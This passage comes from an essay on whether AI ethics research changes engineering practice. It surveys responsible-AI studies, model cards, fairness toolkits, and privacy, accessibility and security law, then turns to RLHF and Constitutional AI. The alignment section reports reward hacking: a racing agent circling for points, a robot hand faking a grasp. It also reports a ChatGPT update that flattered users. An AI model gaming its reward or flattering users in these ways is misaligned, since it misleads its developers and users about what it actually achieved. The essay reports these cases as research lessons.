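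One study in the review largely avoids this problem. Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed the same 26 AI practitioners in 2020 and 2023. Whatever their own experience of AI ethics work, the practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This is good evidence of greater awareness, though 26 people's impressions cannot show how many models anyone tested.

The samples are also heavily Western. Deng and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the share of papers with American participants (about 80% in one place and 38% in another), but only nine papers included anyone from Asia. In one comparison, American tech workers worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese workers hoped it would narrow income gaps between regions. Deng and colleagues treat the Chinese workers' optimism as a sign of low awareness, but it could equally reflect a disagreement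 about what the technology will do.

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published papers that met the review's inclusion criteria. Microsoft sells AI products and created one of the toolkits whose spread the review describes. This is a reason for some caution about the positive findings, though the review also reports many negative ones. A more practical problem is that the 161 papers include Ali and colleagues' interviews, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* and the Finnish study of five companies, so the review's agreement with these is not independent confirmation.

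### What a team does with a model card

Much of the new documentation consists of model cards, short documents that accompany trained models and explain what each model is for, how its developers tested it and where it works badly. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and companies have continued to adopt it since Mitchell and Gebru left Google.

For the speech feature in the clinic's booking app, a card might look like this.

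| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Booking, changing and cancelling appointments in English |
| Unsuitable uses | Describing symptoms or asking for urgent help |
| Test data | 4,000 requests recorded by 500 volunteers |
| Results | Misunderstands 5% of requests from most patients and 20% from patients with certain accents |
| Likely cause | Too few recordings of those accents in the training data |
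| Advice | Offer a receptionist after one failed attempt |

The separate results for each group are probably the most useful part. If one request in ten comes from a patient with one of those accents, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%, which is close to the 5% that most patients experience and hides the 20% rate for patients with those accents. A hospital that wants to reuse the model for a symptom line would also learn that the model is unsuitable for that purpose.

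But a card only discloses a problem, and a product manager can read that the feature fails one request in five for some patients and still release it on the planned date. Cards also go out of date when a team keeps retraining its model, and according to Deng and colleagues, it is often unclear who is responsible for updating them. Some practitioners feared that documentation would become another form to fill in.

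### What a team does with a fairness toolkit

Fairness toolkits, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn, IBM's AIF360 and Google's What-If Tool, are software libraries that compare how a model treats different groups. A team typically supplies the model's predictions, the actual outcomes and each person's group. The toolkit then calculates scores for each group. Some toolkits can also try to reduce a gap between groups, either by changing how the model learns or by adjusting its predictions afterwards.

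The calculation is easy, but choosing the right score can be hard. Suppose the clinic uses a model to decide which patients get a reminder call because they are likely to miss an appointment.

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would miss an appointment without a call | 300 | 100 |
| Chosen for a call | 300 | 100 |
| Chosen, and would have missed it | 240 | 80 |

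One common measure, disparate impact, compares how often each group is chosen. The clinic calls 10% of older patients and 30% of younger ones, a ratio of 0.33. Under a rule of thumb from American employment law, anything below 0.8 is a warning sign. Another measure, equal opportunity, compares only the people who need a call. Among them, the model finds 240 of 300 younger patients and 80 of 100 older ones, or 80% of each group, so this measure shows no gap.

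Equal opportunity is probably the better choice here, since a reminder is of little use to someone who would have come anyway. If the clinic called 200 more older patients to even out the rates, at most 20 of them would be people who were going to miss an appointment. Equal rates might matter more for a model that allocates something everyone wants, such as earlier appointments. The toolkit can calculate both measures but can't determine which one suits the team's product.

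Deng and colleagues cite interview studies from 2021, 2022 and 2025 in which practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits did not understand the difference between the fairness measures in them. In a 2023 study, many ran every measure in the toolkit and then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Others tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex. This often fails because a model can infer sex from other data, and it also prevents the team from comparing results for men and women. Companies also restrict the collection of demographic data, often for good privacy reasons, which can make such comparisons impossible.

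### What did not improve

In more than 120 of the 161 papers, researchers found that people doing responsible AI work often lacked the expertise for it. Data scientists struggled to explain fairness results to managers, and compliance staff struggled to turn policies into instructions engineers could follow. Generative AI has made the work harder because a fair answer is difficult to define when a model can write almost anything.

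More than 120 of the 161 papers also describe companies giving responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. This complaint continued after the early years. Only 54 of the papers appeared before 2023, so even if all of them included it, at least 67 of the 107 later papers must include it too.

Responsible AI staff often work within schedules and budgets that model developers or product teams set. In studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said this left time only for superficial bias checks. Senior managers frequently resisted the work when it would cost money or delay a launch, much as Ali and colleagues had found. Even managers responsible for this work often used their hiring budgets for product development. Start-ups had the most trouble, since a company that may run out of money within months has little time for anything that doesn't help it survive.

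The count does not measure how serious the problem is, because it includes a paper whether one participant complained or all of them did. People who work on security or accessibility would probably also say they have too little time and money. But the consequences seem real. Practitioners described burnout, and some said their colleagues chose other work because it had more resources.

Engineers also still find much of the guidance too abstract, a problem in more than 100 of the papers. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, companies struggled to apply guidelines published by large technology companies, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development, a weakness they shared with Mason's 1986 privacy imperative.

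Practitioners have found some arguments that work on managers. Teams got more support for making models explainable once customers asked for it. The prospect of regulation was especially persuasive in companies that already had a strong legal department. Appeals to long-term profit also helped, but practitioners warned that these appeals tended to produce superficial changes.

### Few decisions and no outcomes

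On the four levels of influence, the review provides good evidence that awareness has grown and reasonable evidence that adoption has grown, at least among specialists and in larger companies. It provides much less evidence of influence on decisions. Some leading firms require an AI tool to meet set risk thresholds before release. This should sometimes delay or change a release, but Deng and colleagues do not count how often it has. Companies have also begun to involve users in testing, though usually after settling a product's main features. Review boards with outside members could in theory stop a product, but they are rare and often lack clear authority.

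The new procedures may also have little effect on decisions. Deng and colleagues cite Lauren Edelman's research on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws. Employers set up policies and complaint procedures, and courts accepted these as evidence of good faith even where treatment of employees had not changed.

The review has almost nothing on outcomes, partly because it excluded studies that looked only at the people who use AI systems. It could hardly show, for example, whether patients with certain accents now find it easier to book an appointment. Most of the studies it covers concern older systems that make predictions. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI, and call for research inside labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

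### Published tests that practitioners do not use

Researchers have published many datasets and tools for measuring representational harm, which occurs when a system demeans a social group, portrays it less favorably than others or ignores its existence. For example, a chatbot might assume that every nurse is a woman. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who evaluated systems based on large language models for their jobs. The interviewees knew of a range of published tests and wanted to use them, but no more than two of them used any one test.

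Many participants doubted that the tests measured what their creators intended. One examined a dataset for detecting gender bias and found that many examples merely contained words related to gender. Others found mislabelled examples. Half were uneasy about using any public dataset, because a model may have been trained on the answers and would then score well without being less biased.

Every participant had also rejected a test because it did not suit their product. A team building a chatbot to answer office workers' questions learns little from a test based on casual conversation, and a test for one country's stereotypes may miss those of another. Even a suitable test could produce a score that nobody knew how to use. One participant asked, "when will this number become problematic?" Some participants gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to fix. This saves time, but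 the company may never learn how common those harms are.

Other obstacles were unrelated to quality. Some companies could not send customers' data to an outside tool, or could not use a dataset because of its licence. One company preferred a short list of cases that must never fail, as in ordinary software testing, but a participant there did not know how to reduce a large benchmark to 30 such cases. Others had no time to look for a published test.

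Many of these practitioners wrote their own tests instead, so low use of published tools does not mean that companies measure nothing. A test built for one product may well suit it better than a published one, but outsiders cannot inspect a private test or use it to compare companies. Each team may also repeat mistakes that another has already found.

Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that they probably reached people who had trouble with the tests. Their 73 cold emails produced one interview, and they found the other participants mostly through personal contacts, referrals and social media. The study was a Microsoft Research project and shares an author, Hanna Wallach, with the review. It is useful for explaining why a team might reject a test, but not for estimating how many do.

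### Engineers who see no problem with their own model

Harvey's participants wanted to measure harm, but most of the people studied in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did not. Between April and November 2023, the researchers spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible AI throughout its work. Observation was more informative than another set of interviews because the researchers could compare what the governance team had set up with what data scientists did.

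The governance team had prepared templates, training and step-by-step instructions, and coached people through them. Data scientists largely ignored the assessment templates. One filled in the parts of a design template that helped with her immediate task and skipped the section on fairness. Another team completed its templates after the work was done, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately said the project had none.

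The procedures existed but people did not follow them, which is the simpler form of decoupling. This is only one organisation, but it would probably have looked impressive in a survey asking whether companies had a governance team and an assessment process.

Nahar and colleagues suspected that news coverage was partly to blame. Data scientists had heard so much about race and gender bias in hiring or criminal justice that they thought responsible AI was about little else, so a team forecasting demand for spare parts could conclude that it had nothing to worry about. This complicates the hopeful result about students who recognised the Volkswagen scandal, because a famous case may help people who face a very similar choice but persuade others that the problem doesn't concern them.

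The researchers therefore used a language model to write short stories about harm from each participant's own project. They wanted the stories to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one example, a system that schedules lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance, until it breaks down and traps the disabled employee who depends on it. The harm results from a sensible-looking rule about usage, without malice or prejudice.

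A controlled study tested the idea with 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already advocates of responsible AI. Participants first looked for possible harms in their own project without help, then did a similar task with either these stories or plainer ones of about the same length.

| | Plain stories | Surprising stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
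| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The difference in time is large and remained after the researchers controlled for experience and prior interest. The categories are harder to interpret because the system that wrote the surprising stories drew partly on the same list of harms that the researchers later used to sort participants' answers. The stories may therefore have supplied some of the answers as well as encouraging people to think. Some of the surprising stories were also far-fetched. In a separate check, 89% of the surprising stories counted as relevant to the product, compared with 98% of the plain ones.

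Two months later, the researchers asked 25 of the participants whether they had changed anything, and nine replied. The six who had seen surprising stories described practical steps, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. None of the three who had seen plain stories reported a concrete change to their own work. Nine replies are far too few for a firm conclusion, and people who had made changes were probably more willing to reply. A company could run a better test by giving the stories to a random half of its teams and comparing the two groups' records of design changes a year later.

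## Where outside norms did change engineering: medicine, privacy, accessibility and security

Software teams that skip a responsible AI template still give users a privacy notice, check their code for security holes and, less reliably, write image descriptions for blind users. Much of the pressure to do these things came from outside the teams, including from legislators, disability campaigners and people who broke into computers. Researchers can use these cases to test the usual explanations for why computer ethics had little influence: that its principles were vague, that programmers had no licence to lose, that ethics staff lacked authority, or that good conduct cost too much.

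### What medicine has that AI development lacks

AI ethics borrowed heavily from medicine. By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, many of them close to the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that the principles might work less well in AI development because it lacks four supports that medicine has.

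| Support | In medicine | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Common aims and duties to a client | Doctors share the aim of improving patients' health and owe patients a duty to act in their interest | Developers, users and the people affected often want different things, and companies answer to shareholders |
| Professional history and norms | Doctors have revised their standards over centuries, often after scandals | Developers come from many disciplines, and their codes are short and theoretical |
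| Proven methods for applying principles | Ethics committees, hospital policies and past cases turn principles into decisions | Researchers have mostly tried methods such as value sensitive design in universities |
| Accountability | Patients can sue, and a doctor can lose the right to practise | A professional society can expel a member, who can carry on working |

One objection is that hospitals also need money and private companies develop many new drugs. Mittelstadt calls these similarities superficial, since strict regulation keeps medical institutions from sacrificing patients to profit. That reply is fair, but it weakens his point about common aims. If regulation keeps a hospital's aims in line with its patients' interests, those common aims may depend largely on accountability.

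Research on codes of ethics also suggests that accountability matters. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, call bioethics a "success case" because some of its debates led to legislation, such as bans on human cloning. They also ask whether it is fair to compare AI ethics with a tradition that goes back to Hippocrates. The age gap is smaller than this suggests, because the research ethics board, one of the most effective institutions in medical ethics, became a legal requirement in the United States only in the 1970s, shortly before computer ethics got its name.

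### From Tuskegee to research ethics boards

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following several hundred Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. Its doctors misled the men about their care and withheld penicillin after it became the standard treatment in the 1940s. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, objected internally from 1966, but the study continued. It ended in 1972, after he took the story to a journalist.

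The doctors involved had licences, a shared aim and a long professional tradition. The American Medical Association's code of ethics dated from 1847. So at least two of Mittelstadt's four supports were in place for all 40 years, and they did not protect the men. Buxtun's experience also closely resembled that of the engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed.

Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, two years after the exposure. The Belmont Report, which later helped Friedman's team define consent to cookies, followed in 1978. Under the resulting rules, a university researcher with federal funding must submit a plan to a board before recruiting anyone. The plan covers the risks, how the researcher will find participants and what the researcher will tell them. The board has at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the university. It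 can demand changes or refuse permission, and university officials cannot approve a study it has rejected. Few of the corporate ethics reviewers whom Ali and colleagues described had similar power.

Review boards don't guarantee good research, and some researchers complain that they mostly produce paperwork. They would also be hard to copy in software, because a medical study has a protocol and a starting date, while a team may change a booking app every week. A company that tests a new sign-up page on its own customers usually doesn't need a board's approval.

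### Privacy: five principles and a long wait

Privacy took much longer. Maldoff and Tene's *Born in the USA* (2019) traces the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) back to *Privacy and Freedom*, a 1967 book by the American scholar Alan Westin. It laid the foundation for a 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The committee included law professors, state legislators, computer executives and Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who became a well-known critic of his own field. According to the report, most members probably felt no urgency about the subject when they first met in 1972, but they changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses.

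The committee proposed five principles of fair information practice. They are short and fairly abstract, but each describes something an organisation must do or let a person do. The GDPR contains clear later versions of most of them.

| 1973 principle | Related duty under the GDPR | Possible task for the clinic's app team |
|---|---|---|
| No secret record systems | Tell people about the data and keep a register of its uses | List every database that holds patient details |
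| People can find out what is in their record | Give people a copy on request | Build an export function |
| No new uses without consent | Limit data to compatible purposes, unless there is another legal basis | Stop the marketing system from reading appointments |
| People can correct their record | Fix inaccurate data | Let patients edit their details |
| Data is reliable and safe from misuse | Secure the data and report serious breaches to a regulator within 72 hours | Encrypt records and set up alerts |

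The committee wanted Congress to write the principles into law, with criminal penalties and civil remedies for violations, rather than rely on persuasion. Congress partly did so in the Privacy Act of 1974, which applies to federal agencies. DON CIO's *Fair Information Practices* (2010), a US Navy privacy page, describes the Act as largely based on the principles. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a revised version in 1980, and the Council of Europe put similar rules into a treaty in 1981. An EU directive followed in 1995, and the GDPR, which allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, took effect in 2018. That was 45 years after the committee's report, more than twice as long as Wolf's estimate for middleware. Gellman (2025), in *Fair Information Practices*, says the principles still underlie many national privacy laws.

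American companies began hiring privacy staff well before that. In 1997 AOL dropped a plan to sell its customers' phone numbers after a public outcry, and in 2000 the advertising company DoubleClick backed away from linking people's browsing to their names. The main association for privacy professionals, founded in 2000, had 10,000 members by 2012 and more than 40,000 by 2018. Its 2015 survey with the accounting firm EY found that American companies had larger average privacy budgets than European ones, although Europe had the stricter general law. Maldoff and Tene interpret this as evidence that concern for reputation and trust can lead companies to fund privacy work. Tene was a vice-president of the association, so he had some reason to favor the profession, but the growth in membership is hard to dispute.

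A 2002 California law gave managers a reason to spend money on encryption. It required organisations to tell residents when someone had probably obtained their unencrypted personal information. A clinic that lost a laptop full of patient records had to write to every patient, though normally not if the records were encrypted. An engineer who wanted encryption could now compare its price with the cost of those letters and any bad publicity. All 50 states eventually passed similar laws.

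The effects on users are less clear. Third-party trackers, which send data about an app's users to other companies, are a useful check because they are visible in the app's code. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) compared Android apps from the two periods and found limited change in how common these trackers were. The comparison cannot isolate the law's effect, since tracking might have grown without it.

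Many programmers also dislike the law. *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance* (2024) surveyed developers of open-source software and found mostly negative views, including complaints that the rules were difficult to implement and compliance was difficult to verify. Hundreds of websites avoided the work by blocking European visitors when the GDPR took effect. A law can therefore change what engineers do without persuading them that it is right. Their disagreement matters more when the work needs their judgement. A programmer who resents the law can still write a working export function, but may not look very hard for data that the team could stop collecting.

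### Accessibility: a clear test that most home pages fail

The US Rehabilitation Act of 1973 and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 predated the web and banned discrimination in general terms. In 1999 the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes web standards, published the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). The guidelines turned equal access into items a developer can check, such as text descriptions of images for screen readers to speak and labels on form fields.

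The rule on contrast is especially precise. It uses a scale of brightness, or luminance, from 0 for black to 1 for white:

contrast = (luminance of the lighter colour + 0.05) / (luminance of the darker colour + 0.05)

The accessibility level most laws refer to requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 for text of ordinary size. Pale grey letters with a luminance of 0.32 on a white page have a ratio of 1.05 / 0.37, or about 2.8, so they fail. A designer may think 4.5 is too strict, but everyone who runs the test will get the same result. When engineers asked what fairness score to aim for, ethics staff could seldom give them such a definite answer.

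Yet most popular websites fail automated accessibility checks. WebAIM, an American accessibility organisation, has run these checks on the home pages of the top million websites every year since 2019. Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, gives the share with detectable failures as 97.8% in 2019, 94.8% in 2025 and 95.9% in 2026. WebAIM also found that the average number of errors per page rose from 51 in 2025 to 56.1 in 2026. Chance alone seems unlikely to explain the latest rise in the failure rate, although Ott suggests that a statistician would call it normal variation. In a sample of a million pages, chance would rarely move the figure by even a tenth of a point. Changes in which sites make the list could explain part of the rise.

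The failure rate makes progress look slower than it was, because one error is enough to fail a page. WebAIM (2025) found that about a third of home pages had ten errors or fewer and that this group had been growing, though pages with many errors had got worse. The average page also had 61% more elements than six years earlier, so developers may have been making fewer errors per element, though visitors still had to get past all of them.

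Automated checks also miss many accessibility errors. HTTP Archive, which tracks how websites are built, cites a British government comparison in which each popular tool found less than half of them, so a page can pass and still be inaccessible. A commenter on WebAIM's site, who refurbishes computers for disabled people, complained that audits ignore cookie consent pop-ups. Someone who needs 10 to 15 seconds to steer a pointer to a button has to do it again on nearly every new site. Companies added many of those pop-ups to comply with privacy law, so privacy rules have made accessibility harder to achieve.

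Six kinds of error, including low contrast, missing image descriptions and missing form labels, made up 96% of the accessibility errors detected in 2025. Developers know how to fix all six, so vague guidance cannot explain why they persist. WebAIM thinks barriers remain partly because organisations easily overlook their effect on disabled people. For example, a shop may never learn that blind customers tried to buy something and could not.

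Weak enforcement is another likely reason. The US Department of Justice began work on web rules for state and local governments in 2010, withdrew them in 2017 and started again in 2023. Its 2024 final rule required larger governments to meet a version of WCAG by 24 April 2026. Four days before that date, the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) extended the deadline by a year and moved the one for smaller governments to April 2028. Universities and an office that represents small governments had said they lacked the money and technical staff.

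Some of those governments probably did need longer. But Deng and colleagues recommend that policymakers use the expectation of regulation to get companies to build up their responsible AI work in advance, and a last-minute postponement undermines that approach. Governments that had spent money to meet the original deadline gained nothing over those that had waited. Sims (2026), in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*, argues that the new timetable is also tight and that governments should concentrate on what they buy. That seems sensible, because the rule also covers websites and apps that contractors provide, and suppliers who want a contract have a reason to make them accessible.

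WebAIM's 2025 figures are weak evidence that legal duties improve accessibility. Home pages on .gov domains, which American public bodies use, averaged 19.6 errors, against 51 for the whole sample. Federal agencies have had to meet technical accessibility standards since 2001. Part of the gap has other causes, since English-language pages averaged 39.8 errors and government pages seldom carry advertising, which is associated with more errors. Even so, .gov pages had about half as many errors as the average English-language page.

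It is too early to judge the European Accessibility Act, which took effect in June 2025 and covers many private businesses. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) contrasts the Act with WebAIM's worse global results, but WebAIM scanned the pages only about eight months after the Act took effect, and the Act probably doesn't apply to most of the million sites.

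### Security: attacks that customers noticed

Computer scientists understood the need for security decades before most software companies gave it priority. Willis Ware, the engineer who chaired the 1973 privacy committee, was also responsible for a report on security controls for a Pentagon advisory board, which EPIC, an American privacy group, dates to 1970. For about 30 years, then, security had much the same problem as computer ethics, since experts knew what was wrong but most companies ignored them when building products.

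In July 2001 a worm called Code Red spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software and infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. The consultancy Gartner then advised businesses hit by both worms to look for alternatives to Microsoft's server. Software licences generally ruled out compensation for such damage, so losing customers was a bigger threat to Microsoft than lawsuits were.

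On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told all employees in a memo to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. The company halted most new work on Windows for about two months while thousands of its developers took security training and searched existing code for flaws. In 2004 it made a standard security process compulsory for most of its major products. Under this process, a team diagrams how data moves through its product and considers how an attacker could abuse each connection. It later runs tools that look for known kinds of programming mistakes. Before release, security specialists review the product and can hold it back until the team fixes serious problems.

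Most responsible AI reviewers lack this authority. Microsoft's security staff had it because the most powerful person in the company had publicly ranked their work above new features.

The reform didn't stop the attacks at once. Two more worms, Slammer and Blaster, caused widespread disruption in 2003. Microsoft had already published fixes for the flaws they used, but many customers had never installed the fixes. In 2004, Microsoft turned on the Windows XP firewall by default, which protected people who knew nothing about security.

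Companies also began paying outsiders for finding flaws. Netscape tried this in 1995, Mozilla offered $500 per serious flaw from 2004, and Google started a programme for its browser in 2010. Microsoft held out until 2013, when it offered up to $100,000 for new ways around Windows' defences. In these programmes, the company states which products people may test. Researchers report flaws privately, and the company reproduces each flaw, pays according to its severity, and normally publishes the details after releasing a fix.

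These payments gave companies a reason to welcome people who criticise their products. Ethics has no close equivalent, mainly because a security researcher can prove that a flaw exists by breaking in, while nobody can demonstrate in the same way that a booking app should not collect locations. Criminals will also pay for an unreported flaw, so a company that ignores the researcher runs a risk that it doesn't run by ignoring an ethicist.

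The improvement is hard to measure, because a company that pays for reports of flaws will record more of them even if its software is getting safer. But the effect on decisions is clear enough, since Microsoft delayed its most important product to do the security work.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares these cases with voluntary ethics principles for software on five conditions that might explain the differences. The entries are judgements, and several are debatable.

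| Case | Legal force | A test that can be run | Someone with a budget | A visible disaster | Commercial benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research | Strong since 1974 | Partly; a board reviews the plan | Yes | Tuskegee | Little | Boards can stop a study |
| Privacy | Patchy, then strong in the EU | For some duties | Yes, in larger companies | Data breaches and scandals | Some, through trust | New routines, but limited change in app tracking |
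| Accessibility | Patchy and often delayed | Yes, for under half of errors | Seldom | None that most people noticed | Some, but easy to miss | A clear standard that most home pages fail |
| Security at Microsoft | Weak | Yes, for many flaws | Yes | Code Red and Nimda | Strong | Delayed releases and compulsory reviews |
| Voluntary ethics principles | None | Seldom | Seldom | Sometimes | Mixed | Mostly awareness |

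Privacy and security both changed engineering although programmers had no licence to lose and no common aim like a patient's health, so these two gaps are weak explanations for the limited influence of computer ethics. Corrêa and colleagues ask who could be held to standards if programming is not a regulated profession. Privacy law imposes them on the employer. The failure of licensing therefore matters less than its supporters feared, at least for duties that a company can carry out.

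The lack of a practical test is still a partial explanation for the limited influence of computer ethics. Security benefited from having a test, and privacy law is harder to follow without one. But accessibility has the clearest test in the table and some of the weakest results, so better guidance would probably not have been enough for computer ethics either.

Microsoft reformed its security practices under little legal pressure, and accessibility laws on their own have achieved less than their drafters hoped. Law seems to work best when it makes neglect expensive, as California did by requiring companies to notify people of data breaches, and when companies believe the deadline will be enforced.

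The best explanation is that outside norms change engineering only when ignoring them would hurt the organisation and someone inside has the authority to spend money or delay a release because of them. The threat can come from a regulator, a customer or a funder. Medical research, privacy and security usually had both the threat and a person with that authority. Accessibility and ethics principles mostly lacked both, and the harm from ignoring them fell on people who had little power over the company.

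This conclusion is tentative. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only five cases, so several other explanations would fit it equally well. The cases were also chosen with some knowledge of their outcomes, which makes it tempting to pick conditions that fit them. A fairer sample would include outside norms that failed and are now mostly forgotten.

The conditions also cause one another. The Tuskegee study led to a law, and privacy laws led companies to create privacy budgets, so a budget may be a sign that a norm has already succeeded. American states passed their breach laws in different years, so researchers can make a better comparison by checking whether companies encrypted more data soon after their own state acted, while companies in other states did not.

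### The influence that passed through law

Privacy is also the best argument against the idea that scholarship had little influence. Westin's book helped shape the 1973 principles, and versions of them now bind nearly every company that handles Europeans' data. A survey asking programmers whether they had read Westin would miss almost all of this influence, even where it determines what a team builds.

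The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who sat on the ACM task force that opposed licensing, argued that privacy problems arise when information moves out of the context in which someone shared it. For instance, a patient may willingly tell a receptionist about an illness but be appalled if an advertiser finds out. Maldoff and Tene report that her view influenced the Federal Trade Commission, which in 2012 urged companies to give people extra notice of any data practice that was not "commonly accepted".

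They also see Nissenbaum's approach in the GDPR, which uses the word "context" 57 times, compared with six in the directive it replaced. This evidence is weaker, because the GDPR is several times longer than the directive and "context" is a common word. The GDPR's test of what people can reasonably expect also resembles one that an American judge set out in 1967, long before Nissenbaum's 2010 book. The law does resemble her approach, but that does not show that its drafters took the idea from her.

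How much credit computer ethics deserves also depends on how the field is defined. Westin wrote nine years before Maner named it, and the 1973 committee drew on law, management and social services as well as computer science. The GDPR is a major success for computer ethics if the field includes all careful thinking about computers and morality, but the narrower field that took shape in the 1980s can claim a share of that success, mostly through people like Nissenbaum.

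On either definition, the objection is right about privacy, where "limited influence" should mean limited direct influence. It is harder to apply to the other computing cases. Accessibility owes more to the disability rights movement than to philosophers, and Microsoft changed its approach to security because its customers were under attack. Privacy scholars were also able to work through the law partly because their principles described duties that a legislature could impose on any organisation with a database. Mason's advice not to "unduly invade" anyone's privacy, published 13 years after the HEW report, would have been much harder to turn into law.

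## How alignment research enters the training and testing of frontier models

Alignment research has reached engineers much faster than the privacy principles behind the GDPR did. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described a way to train a program from people's judgements instead of a written goal. By November 2022, OpenAI had used the method to train its chatbot, ChatGPT.

### Learning from human feedback

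Alignment researchers were working on the problem Wiener had illustrated with his bottle factory. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points, assuming that a program that scored well would also finish the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. This is called reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend.

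In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues replaced the written goal with a person's comparisons of behaviour. A simulated robot starts by moving at random. A person watches two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picks the one closer to the desired behaviour. A program called the reward model learns to score clips to match the person's choices. The robot practises to raise its score, the person compares new clips, and the cycle repeats.

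The reward model turns its scores into a prediction of what the person will choose:

P(person prefers A to B) = e^score(A) / (e^score(A) + e^score(B))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is about 73%. If the person picks B, the training process lowers A's score and raises B's.

The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, and nobody had to define a backflip in code. But the method rewarded whatever looked right. In another test, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between it and the camera, so that the hand only seemed to be holding the object.

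Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to the language model GPT-3 in a 2022 paper on InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which scored answers. Finally, the team trained the language model to write answers that scored well, with a penalty for drifting too far from what it had learned in the first step.

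Contractors preferred the answers of a model with extra training and 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3's, which had 175 billion parameters. Even for the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The models with extra training were also more truthful, but they did no better on the team's tests of bias. OpenAI made them the default for its paying customers in January 2022 and trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

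Other labs adopted the method. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for example, lists human preference data among the material used in the later stages of that model's training. The weakness seen in the robot hand also persisted. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and later attributed the flattery partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

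### Training on written principles

Human feedback is expensive to collect, and people can't easily tell from thousands of separate choices which rule a model has learned. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic instead wrote short principles and had a model use them to judge its own answers.

In one of their examples, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's first draft recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to criticise the draft for anything harmful or illegal and rewrite it. In the new version, the model refuses and explains that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers collect many such rewrites and train the model on them. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers against a principle. The researchers use its choices instead of the contractors' rankings to train a reward model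 for harmlessness, though people still rank answers for helpfulness.

Anthropic published the principles for its Claude models in May 2023. Some came from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others from Apple's terms of service. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document that explains why the company wants Claude to behave in particular ways. Its main author, Amanda Askell, trained as a philosopher, so at least one frontier lab has given a philosopher a direct part in shaping its product.

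OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, in May 2024. It ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of the business that built an app, and the business's instructions above the user's. In December 2024 OpenAI described a way to train models on such rules, called deliberative alignment. A model first answers difficult requests that include the relevant rules, and writes out its reasoning. A second model, also given the rules, discards the poor answers. The first model then trains on the good answers with the rules removed from the requests, so that it has to recall them. A final round of training rewards answers that follow the rules.

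When a model's answer conflicts with a written principle, training changes the model, and a lab can repeat this many thousands of times. Computer ethics had no equivalent step, and reading the ACM's code had no detectable effect on software developers' answers to ethical questions. The model also faces no pressure from managers or launch dates, although the people who choose the principles do.

The method also avoids much of the work of turning a principle into a requirement. A lab can leave a word such as Mason's "unduly" vague and let a model interpret it case by case. Reviewers then have no precise requirement to check, so the lab has to test the model to find out what it learned.

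### Alignment tests in release documents

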